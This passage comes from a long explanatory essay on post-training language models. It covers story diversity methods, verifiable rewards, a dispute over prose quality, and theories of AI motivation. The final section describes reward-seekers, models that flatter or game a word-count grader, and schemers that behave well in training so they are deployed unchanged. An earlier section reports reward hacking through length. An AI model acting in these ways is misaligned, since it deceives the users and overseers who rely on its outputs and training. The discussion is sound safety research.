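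$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{w}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred story and $y^l$ the rejected one. The researchers rescale the weights for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and the sum equals the number of stories. Suppose a prompt has two similar keeper stories, each with a deviation of 0.2, a painter story with 0.3 and a child story with 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The model then learns nothing from pairs in which a keeper story is preferred.

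The weight works like a bonus on the reward. If judges prefer child stories and painter stories equally often, ordinary DPO leaves the ratio between them unchanged. With weights of 3 for child stories and 1 for painter stories, the loss is lowest when the model behaves as if judges preferred the child story three to one. At the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.1, perfect optimisation would multiply the ratio by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, replacing one collapse with another. Real training stops long before that, and which stories are unusual varies by prompt. But the weights are fixed in advance, so a child story would keep its weight of 3 even if the model came to write little else.

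An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way wrote stories about as varied in meaning as the human-written ones. A model that predicts Reddit upvotes scored their quality close to that of GPT-4o's stories. Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

| Question | New method vs GPT-4o | New method vs ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
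| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
| Which set is more varied? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO was not statistically significant, and the judges hardly agreed on which of those two sets was more varied (agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance).

They also read summaries instead of the stories, to save effort. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote about three anxious new rulers and a newly promoted manager. The diversified model's four summaries describe a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The range is wider, but the last two seem to have nothing to do with the prompt.

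### Testing distance against readers

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, tested diversified DPO against their own method, DivLM, by having people read the stories. DivLM rewards a group of ten stories for covering different genres, tones, styles and names. A language model labels each story, and its labels agreed with people's about 90% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another.

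With ten stories and nine genres, the ideal is two stories in one genre and one in each of the others. If seven of the ten are mysteries, each mystery gets a genre score of $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$, while a story that is alone in its genre gets 1. A story's name score falls as its names appear in more of the other nine stories.

A story receives these bonuses only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and avoids comments about itself. A finished story that ignored the prompt could therefore still receive them, although in practice nearly all the stories followed the prompt.

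The researchers also trained a variant that replaced the four scores with average embedding distance. The table compares versions of the same Llama model. The distances use a scale half as large as the usual one, and human stories for these prompts scored 0.297.

| Measure | Original assistant | Diversified DPO | Distance reward | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 99.7% | 83.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
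| Reaches an ending | 72.6% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 98.5% |
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Share of styles covered | 54% | 66% | 54% | 80% |
| Readers' quality score (1–5) | – | 1.79 | – | 4.02 |
| Readers' variety score (1–5) | – | 2.95 | – | 3.87 |

Diversified DPO had the greatest embedding distance, but readers thought its stories were bad and rated its sets as less varied than DivLM's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers give less credit for variety when the individual stories are poor.

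The test may be unfair to diversified DPO, because the researchers trained it on their own data. The first stage of their method, which only trains the model on more fiction, also produced stories that rarely ended. But a summary of an unfinished story can look much like a summary of a finished one, so the earlier human evaluators could easily have missed this fault.

The model trained on the distance reward is the more useful comparison because it differs from DivLM only in its reward. That training almost doubled the distance, but the model covered no more styles than the original assistant. DivLM reached nearly the same distance without being rewarded for it.

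DivLM's target is arbitrary in another way. It treats an even spread as ideal, so a third of the stories written for a request about a lighthouse should ideally be funny. DivLM also depends on training on fiction first. The researchers trained the base model on 18 million tokens of books, then added back 60% of the difference between the original assistant's weights and the base model's. Adding back less than half left the stories too poor to earn the bonus consistently, and adding back all of it left too little flexibility for training to increase the variety.

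### Rewarding different plans

Two stories can differ in every sentence and still follow the same plan, so *DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces variety before the model starts the story. The model first writes a five-part plan covering the goal and audience, the information and point of view, the structure, the language, and the intended experience for the reader. It then reasons at length and writes the story.

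The researchers taught the format using SFT on examples whose plans GPT-4.1 had written to fit existing answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several versions of the plan's first part, the goal, and a program keeps the set that differ most from one another. The model then writes several versions of the next part for each goal kept, and the program keeps one per branch, again choosing for difference. After five rounds, the model finishes a story for each plan.

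The reward combines a quality score $q$, from a model trained on human preferences, with a diversity score $d$, which counts the word sequences that appear in no other story in the group, relative to the story's length:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,q\,d$$

When a story's quality $q$ is below a threshold, $\lambda$ is set to 0 and the story earns $q$, so the model gets no bonus for bad but unusual text. If $d$ runs from 0 to 1, however, a worse story can earn a higher reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, a story of quality 0.6 with no unique phrases earns 0.3, while a story of quality 0.45 earns 0.45.

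Cao and colleagues report that the method made stories more varied on creative-writing benchmarks without lowering their quality. But the diversity score measures only wording, and Olmo 3's stories became more varied in wording while their meanings converged. If the method does produce different stories, the branching probably matters more than the score, because the program can compare plans by meaning as well as wording.

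### Older rewards for novelty

All these methods compare a story only with a handful of others written for the same prompt, not with earlier work, so a model could earn the full bonus by retelling ten different old stories. An older line of research tried to reward novelty itself.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the 1990s that curiosity and creativity come from a drive to find new patterns. He collected the argument in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). In his account, a learner keeps a record $h$ of everything it has observed and tries to compress it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when it learns to compress the record better:

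$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

where $C$ is the length of the compressed record before and after learning. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 bits to store a page of random letters and still needs 1,000 after studying it. The reward is zero, because there was no pattern to find. A hundredth story about a keeper's last night takes only 200 bits, but studying it doesn't reduce that either, so it also earns nothing. A strange story whose events turn out to follow a rule might go from 1,000 bits to 700 and earn 300. Kant's original nonsense and the familiar story are both boring on this definition, which a simple distance measure can't achieve, since random letters are very far from everything.

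The reward also fades once the learner has found the pattern, so a model trained this way could not keep earning it by reading or writing the same kind of story. But the reward depends on who is learning. A large language model has already compressed an enormous amount of fiction, so an idea that would delight a reader might teach the model nothing, and a program cannot measure the reader's own compression. A learner can also get steadily better at predicting something like a bus timetable, so progress does not guarantee value.

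Creative adversarial networks, which Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced in 2017, consist of two networks trained against each other. One learns from a large collection of paintings to classify whether an image is art and which style it belongs to, such as Cubism or Baroque. The other generates images and earns a reward when the first network labels its image as art but spreads the probability evenly over all the styles.

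This reward is highest for images that are recognisable as art but fit no known style. Elgammal and colleagues reported that viewers could not distinguish the results from contemporary work shown at art fairs. But a muddle of existing styles confuses the classifier as well as a new style would, and nothing in the style reward prevents the generator from making the same ambiguous picture repeatedly. For a story model, the equivalent would be fiction that no classifier could assign to a genre. DivLM does the reverse, as it aims for stories that each have a recognisable genre and together cover all genres.

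### Choosing examples instead

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) avoids defining a reward for creativity. It uses an existing method to combine a base model, which is more varied, with an assistant, which is more reliable. Both models run together, and a program decides which one supplies each token. The assistant supplies punctuation and predictable tokens, and the base model supplies the uncertain ones.

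The researchers used this method to answer 4,000 writing requests three times each. They put markers around the parts that came from the base model, then fine-tuned the assistant on the 12,000 results. The finished model inserts the markers itself, so a single model switches between the two ways of writing. The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one trained on the same texts without markers.

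| Measure | Assistant | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Difference in plot structure (0–1) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Distinct names as a share of all name mentions, per prompt | 18% | 27% | 37% |
| Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Writing-quality model (1–10) | 5.93 | 5.85 | 6.65 |

Most of the gain in plot variety came from the mixed texts, and the markers added more to the quality score. GPT-5 mini judged plot structure and relevance, and a reward model trained on human preferences produced the scores in the last row. The researchers describe the quality as competitive, but relevance and coherence fell in all five models they trained, so the extra variety again came with some drift from the request.

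Three students with a background in language technology compared sets of five short stories from this model and the original assistant. They chose the new model as more creative in 70.3% of comparisons, but as more varied in only 57.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers dropped the quality comparisons because the students agreed with each other less than chance would predict. The automatic measures had shown a large gain in variety, but the students saw a small one at best.

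Sahu and colleagues also tested whether a more varied model learns mathematics better. Varied attempts should help because reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model tries. The researchers used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen3 8B on competition problems from MATH, then tested them on other MATH problems and on AMC, a set from American school competitions. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over three runs.

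| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 37.4 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 47.8 |

On MATH, both models gained 3.5 points from reinforcement learning, so the difference between them existed before it began. The AMC results support the hypothesis better, because the two models started level and only the more varied one improved much. But the experiment doesn't establish that variety was the reason, because the fine-tuning could have changed other things, such as answer length, and the researchers didn't run the same test on the model trained without markers.

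### What judges and measures miss

When Liao and colleagues trained a model on the writing score alone, it reached the highest reward of any they trained, but its compliance with instructions fell below its starting level and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. This is the clearest sign that a model can exploit a story reward, and they call it reward hacking. Length is easy to exploit because raters who like thorough answers teach a reward model that longer is better.

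Wei and colleagues had to add length penalties because their models drifted towards wordy short pieces and thin long ones. DivLM's rules include a fixed penalty for malformed text and a limit on how much a story can gain by adding more names. These rules show where researchers expect problems, but they don't prove that the problems would have occurred.

In most of this evidence, the judge that models exploited was a reward model trained on human choices. It is harder to tell whether models also learn to exploit general language models that act as judges, because some papers use them in both training and testing. If the two judges share a weakness, exploiting it would look like an improvement. The results from RLCS and DivLM are more convincing because people read the final stories. But these readers compared only single stories or small sets, so they would miss a flaw that takes fifty stories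 to notice.

Measures of variety have a similar weakness. Karouzos and colleagues also measured the variety of Olmo 3's stories by whether the texts contradict one another. By that measure, the fully trained models still wrote distinct stories, even though the stories' meanings had moved much closer together by embedding distance. Two stories about a keeper's last night contradict each other if one keeper is a widower and the other never married, but most readers would still call them the same story.

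*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines two features of stories that measures of wording and embedding distance overlook: the emotional arc, or how the mood rises and falls, and the type of opening. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve it. The paper tentatively attributes this to hidden signals in preference data that favour certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. If so, a method that preserves variety in wording and embedding distance can still let a model's stories become less varied in ways nobody measures.

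Image models also start to produce similar pictures late in training, which *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) attributes partly to rewards that score each image alone. Developers could add emotional arcs and openings to the features whose variety DivLM rewards, but they can do this for a feature only after someone notices that it has become repetitive.

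## Do rewards for checkable results produce new ideas, and do they harm the prose?

A reward for stories covers only the features its designers think to measure. Proofs and programs largely avoid that problem because software can check whether a proof holds or a program runs, without anyone having to agree about taste. This kind of reward can also take a model beyond its examples. Imitation training penalizes every step that differs from the training text, while a checking program gives full reward for any route to a correct result, however unusual. Checks also take little compute, so a search can run through millions of attempts, far more than people could rate.

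### A move that people rarely play

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's researchers later said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

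Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* how the program could find such a move. They first trained a network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from human games. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From those games, the researchers trained another network to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, the program searched ahead and at each step explored the move $a$ with the highest value of

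$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result the search has found after that move, $P(a)$ is the probability that the imitation network gives it, and $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it. With $c = 5$, an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets a bonus of only 0.05 after the search has tried other moves 10,000 times, but 0.5 after a million. A long search therefore eventually tries moves that people hardly ever play. As it tries such a move more often, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on the move's average result.

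The researchers also tried taking $P$ from the network trained to win. That network was the stronger player on its own, but the search worked better with the imitation network. They presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning aims for the single best one. The reward was more useful for judging positions.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human examples, only by playing itself, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. But few other problems have complete rules, a clear winner, and an opponent of equal strength whenever the program plays itself.

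### Selecting programs without retraining the model

A checkable goal can also lead to new ideas without changing a model's weights. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind system that needs a starting program and a way to score it. The system shows Gemini models earlier programs that scored well, asks them to propose changes, then runs and scores each new version. A database stores good programs for later prompts and is designed to keep different kinds, so that one early success doesn't dominate.

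AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Scores decided which programs survived, so the results came from the search and the check together with whatever the Gemini models already knew.

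### New results on prime gaps

By 2026, general-purpose models were contributing to new proofs. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improves a term in a bound on unusually large gaps, which had stood for more than 80 years.

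These ideas are new in Boden's historical sense, and outsiders can confirm this more easily than they could for a story. Mathematicians keep track of the best known bound, so a proof of 186 could hardly have been in the training data without anyone noticing.

It is harder to tell which kind of training was responsible. OpenAI published the proofs and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but describes the training only as advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, with some targeted training for professional work. It doesn't say what the rewards were or how long the model searched. Verifiable rewards probably contributed, since they suit mathematics well, but that is an inference. The word "helped" also leaves unclear how much people contributed.

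### More reliable or more capable?

The strongest evidence against crediting the reward came in 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* whether training with verifiable rewards lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. They gave each model many tries at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

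$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, while the trained model always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model 5%. After 18 tries, both have solved about 60%. After 100, the base model has solved 99% and the trained model still 60%.

In experiments on several families of open models, covering mathematics, code and questions about images, the reward-trained models did better when they had few tries, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries grew. In one comparison, the base and trained versions of a model each had 1,024 tries at each of 30 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Both solved 19 problems, the base model alone solved another four, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed.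 Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more reliable at solutions they could already produce. This fits the winner-take-all account, since training can reinforce only what a model has already tried.

Counting any success among 1,024 tries overstates the base model's ability, however. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues knew of this risk and checked the reasoning in some of the solutions to hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a try only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that by this measure the training helped at every number of tries.

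Other researchers changed the training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 16,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically updating its reference model. The trained model beat its starting model even when both had many tries at each problem, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem that a model that always fails gets no signal to learn from. It first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions, and the model learned to solve some kinds of problem that it had never solved before.

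The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore applies to a common way of training, and better methods can overcome it. The 2026 proofs don't establish whether training produced ideas the base model couldn't reach, because nobody outside OpenAI can give Astra's base model a million tries at the same theorem. Even if the base model could find the proof in that many tries, training would still have made the discovery practical.

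### The complaint about prose

In autumn 2026, the startup investor Jared Friedman argued that language models have become worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics. He made the argument in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas the firm would like to fund. He calls the problem structural because the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He adds that the large companies would always put coding ahead of style if they had to choose.

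Friedman offers no measurements, and his firm hopes to invest in a solution. But many users share the impression that models sound more robotic. In *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (2026), the language writer Mignon Fogarty reprints his entry and also reports a count by the company Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models. The share of answers containing "I'd" rose sharply from version to version. This shows that habits of style change between versions, but it is little evidence of whether the writing got worse.

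Lambert had already argued in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that bad AI prose has structural causes, but he blames parts of the process other than rewards for checkable results. Style is one of many qualities that preference training has to balance, and it is among the hardest to measure. Averaging many people's preferences removes quirks. Developers often pay the people who create training data per item, which discourages them from spending time on a rich answer. Companies also train models to avoid strong opinions, which good writing often needs. Lambert agrees with Friedman about priorities, though, and says that no developer is ready to give up any ability in mathematics or code for slightly better prose.

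At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglects one thing for another. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

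This sounds like neglect, but it doesn't rule out Friedman's explanation. Putting effort into coding presumably includes more training on coding rewards, and those rewards could have damaged the model. The two models also differ in other ways. Lambert says that GPT-4.5 reportedly had only light fine-tuning and that OpenAI withdrew it because it was too slow and uneconomic. Altman also had a reason to favour an explanation that implied the next version could fix the problem.

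### How a reward for code could change a story

A coding reward has no direct effect on prose, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the sentences around it, but it could have an indirect effect. Suppose that a model answers half of its coding problems in terse notes and half in full sentences, and that the terse answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40%. Removing the wrong answers, as the optimum under a very weak KL penalty does, leaves 60% terse answers, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If developers repeat this training on new problems with the same difference in accuracy, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1 after the second round and about 58 to 1 after the tenth. Full sentences have then nearly disappeared, although nobody preferred the notes. If the two styles were right equally often, their shares wouldn't change.

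This habit could harm a lighthouse story only if it also spread to requests that no program checks. The best evidence is reassuring. The Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to training on verifiable rewards kept 93% of their variety and wrote stories about as good as the base model's. But these models were small, and large companies may train on such rewards for far longer.

Harm is much easier to demonstrate when a program checks the text itself. Yoon and colleagues' constraint training made answers worse because an answer could pass the check and still be useless to a reader. Friedman's claim is therefore well supported for rewards that score the words people read, but it remains a plausible guess for rewards based on unit tests for code.

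### The autumn 2026 models

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were better at code and, by their account, better at communicating. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's claims about Astra's writing are mostly about work documents, which it says match the user's templates and style and leave out needless context.

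OpenAI followed with two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it says it trained with methods similar to Astra's (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), their answers in technical and coding conversations are slightly shorter, with less jargon and fewer odd phrases.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model that leads in coding and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic also says the model is easier to understand, puts key information earlier and follows writing instructions more closely, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026) quotes two early testers whom Anthropic had selected, an engineer at the payments firm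 Ramp and another at a trading company, who both found the writing easier to follow than before.

Testimonials about status reports are little help to anyone who wants fiction. The September claims address the complaint that GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read. Friedman's complaint is about voice, which can sound like a machine's even when the writing is clear.

Sudowrite, which sells software for writing novels, called its early tests of Astra promising in *New AI Model* (2026). It said Astra "sounds a bit more human than prior GPTs", but that the company still had much to learn about the model's long fiction. Katie Parrott, who tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for the publication Every, praised its use of style guides but thought truly human prose was still out of reach, and wondered whether models had reached a plateau.

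Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, analysed replies from August and September to measure how the style of Anthropic's models had changed. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports that ten of the twelve style indicators moved in the direction Arena considers better.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
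| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per reply | 453 | 481 |

Opus 5.5 averages about one em dash for every two or three replies, down from about seven per reply in an earlier version. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted an average of 3.2 per 1,000 words in eight published essays by people, with a range from 0.3 to 17. Opus 5.5 is now well below that average, which looks more like the removal of a well-known sign of AI writing than a move towards human writing. One habit can nearly vanish between versions while coding improves, but a punctuation mark is about the easiest feature of style to change.

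Sina Tech's *Claude Opus 5.5 vs GPT 6 Sol* (2026) comes closer to testing voice. A Chinese reviewer gave eight writing tasks, including a very short story, a lyrical essay and a satire in the manner of Lu Xun, to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, an older model included as the best writer so far. Opus 5.5 got the top grade five times, Opus 4.6 three times and Sol never. For a story set in a convenience store at three in the morning, Opus 5.5 used the title "abandon", the first word in the vocabulary book of a student who keeps starting again from page one. Sol's story was just over 500 characters long, though the reviewer had asked for about 800.

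Using an older model as the benchmark gives Friedman some support, because it suggests that the releases in between had not improved on it. The reviewer still thought Opus 4.6 almost unbeatable for style alone. But this was one person's verdict on single samples, and the article gives no sign that the reviewer read them blind. No one seems to have published a blind test of these models' fiction. Arena's users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, but its style figures are counts and don't measure which prose anyone preferred.

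### Reward, neglect or teacher data

Narrow training data is another possible cause, besides the reward and neglect. A model fine-tuned on another model's answers picks up that model's habits before any reward is involved. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety this way, because its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answers came from two related models.

Freeburg's experiment shows how much a model's prose depends on its developer's choices. Twelve models from five companies wrote essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without formatting, headings and bullet points almost disappeared from all the models' essays, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 as a model that answers without extended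 reasoning, so long training on checkable problems is not an obvious source of its em dashes.

Freeburg argues that pretraining on web text full of formatting makes models tend to use dashes as dividers, and that RLHF then strengthens or removes this tendency. The base version of one Llama model used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, and the finished version used none. But ten samples at that rate contain only a handful of dashes. This comparison also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT, so the answers Meta chose for fine-tuning could have removed the dashes instead.

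Ignoring style doesn't in itself change a model's weights. Something else has to alter the prose, such as drift from the coding reward or habits learned from a teacher model, and neglect means that nobody corrects it. Friedman and Altman could therefore both be right about GPT-5.2. They disagree about whether the prose can be corrected without losing some coding ability, as it must be if the problem is structural, or with little more than attention, as should be possible if it was an oversight. The evidence from Opus 5.5 supports Altman's view on clarity and punctuation, but the evidence on voice is too thin to favour either.

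A controlled experiment could separate the causes, because they predict different things.

| Cause | When the prose gets worse | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| The coding reward | During training on code, and more the longer it lasts | Less of that training, or style training that lowers coding scores |
| Neglect | Whenever other training alters it unnoticed | Style training, with coding scores unchanged |
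| Teacher data | During SFT, before any reward | Answers from people or from many models |

Researchers would need eight copies of one base model. In SFT, half would learn from human answers and half from a single teacher model. Half of each group would then train for a long time on coding rewards, since a short run might do no harm even if a long one would. Half of each resulting group would get extra training on style. Expert and non-expert readers would compare the stories without knowing which model wrote them, and researchers would use coding tests to check whether any improvement came with a loss of coding ability.

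A company could do part of this for much less money. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so they could give the same story requests to copies from before, during and after the coding stage and ask readers to compare the stories. They could also test the copies of GPT-4o that were each fine-tuned on one author's books. That training removed most of the assistant's voice, but Chakrabarty and colleagues judged the copies only on their prose. A coding test would show whether the training had also made them worse at coding.

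## Why would different objectives leave a model with different motivations?

Readers and coding tests can show what a model produces, but not what it is aiming at. A motivation here means a tendency to choose actions because of their expected results. Researchers infer it from behaviour, and the word implies nothing about whether a model experiences anything.

Suppose a trained model answers a request with a good lighthouse story. It might be playing a character drawn from human text, a conscientious writer who would tell the story this way. It might be writing what it expects the reader to like, or using the story to get a high score. All three motivations produce the same story in training, because readers like good stories and the reward model gives high scores to what readers like, but they lead to different behavior in new situations.

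| New situation | Continues a conscientious writer | Aims at the reader's approval | Aims at a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner asks for an honest opinion of a weak story | Points out the weaknesses | Praises the story | Gives whichever answer it expects to score well |
| The scoring program turns out to check only the word count | Writes a good story | Writes a good story | Writes anything of the right length |
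| Nobody will read or score the story | Writes a good story | Has no reason to take trouble | Has no reason to take trouble |

### Why more training may not settle it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or a program. A reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

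This follows from the training objective. If two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ give the same answer to every request $x$ in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, then for any reward $r$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r(x, \pi_1(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r(x, \pi_2(x))\right]$$

and the reward gives training no reason to prefer either.

The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the two policies differ. For example, a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always there. Developers can correct this by moving the coin, so that running right no longer earns the reward. But the remedy may fail with a model that aims at the score. If developers add requests where flattery and honesty conflict, and reward honesty, such a model will be honest there too. It will match the intended behaviour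 as long as it can work out what the grader rewards.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps only a little. Some models do write about their graders, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, and that its written reasoning often doesn't clearly correspond to its final action.

### Training as selection

If reward can't separate the motivations, something else must determine which one a model ends up with. The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains the outcome by cause and effect. A generative model contains many cognitive patterns, which are pieces of computation that drive some of its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions led to reward, so the patterns most likely to drive the finished model are those whose actions in training did most to get them selected.

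The model's causal graph puts the possible effects of an action in order. For a lighthouse story, it would run roughly like this:

the story has a warm ending → the judge likes it → the answer gets a high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed model → that influence has further effects in the world

A pattern can aim at any point on this chain and still produce the warm ending. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three main families by where they aim, and says these aren't exhaustive.

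Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, aim for influence over the deployed model or for something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward.

**Schemers** aim at something beyond that influence. A schemer might write good stories in training only so that its developers deploy it unchanged, because it has a long-term goal that requires power. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this.

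**Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives that aim at steps leading to reward rather than at reward itself. One drive might favour warm endings, another agreeing with the user, and a third meeting word limits. Together they produce high scores on the training tasks.

The members of a family can differ from one another too. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action according to its return, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

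$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a grader scores a novel chapter by chapter and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Revealing a character's secret now earns 1 for this chapter and 0 for the next. Holding it back earns 0 now and 1.5 in the next chapter. A pattern that aims at the total reward holds the secret back, because 1.5 is more than 1. A pattern that aims at the return on the present action reveals it, because discounting reduces the later reward to 0.75. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an answer, and in that case Redwood Research expects the two patterns to behave alike.

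An influence-seeker, also in the first family, would give up reward altogether if that helped it stay in the model. Redwood Research warns that developers who notice a reward-seeker and train against what they noticed may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer, either of which is harder to detect.

Since all three families can fit the reward about equally well, which one emerges depends on which patterns are easiest for training to build. Training reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere in every task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer must also reason that scoring well serves its real goal for now, and this step may fade if it never makes a difference in training. A kludge, however, can start from habits the model already has, which may matter more in practice. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise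 at all.

The model's author has since noted that its graph leaves out reflection, an AI's deliberation about its own aims, and thinks this might turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. Suppose an AI has one drive towards warm endings and another towards following the brief, and a user asks for a bleak story. The AI may reason its way to a rule about which drive should win and apply it in many other cases, although no reward ever selected for that rule. The author also expects motivations to change after deployment, once AI systems have better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives that evolution didn't select for directly.

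### Choosing a character

The behavioral selection model describes what survives training but explains little about where the patterns come from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic paper, sets out an answer that others had proposed before. To predict human text, a model has to predict people. In the paper's example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model continued the passage with David torn between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, which it could hardly have done without representing what each of them wanted. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

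To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. In a strict version of the idea, training updates the model's beliefs about its character by Bayes' rule:

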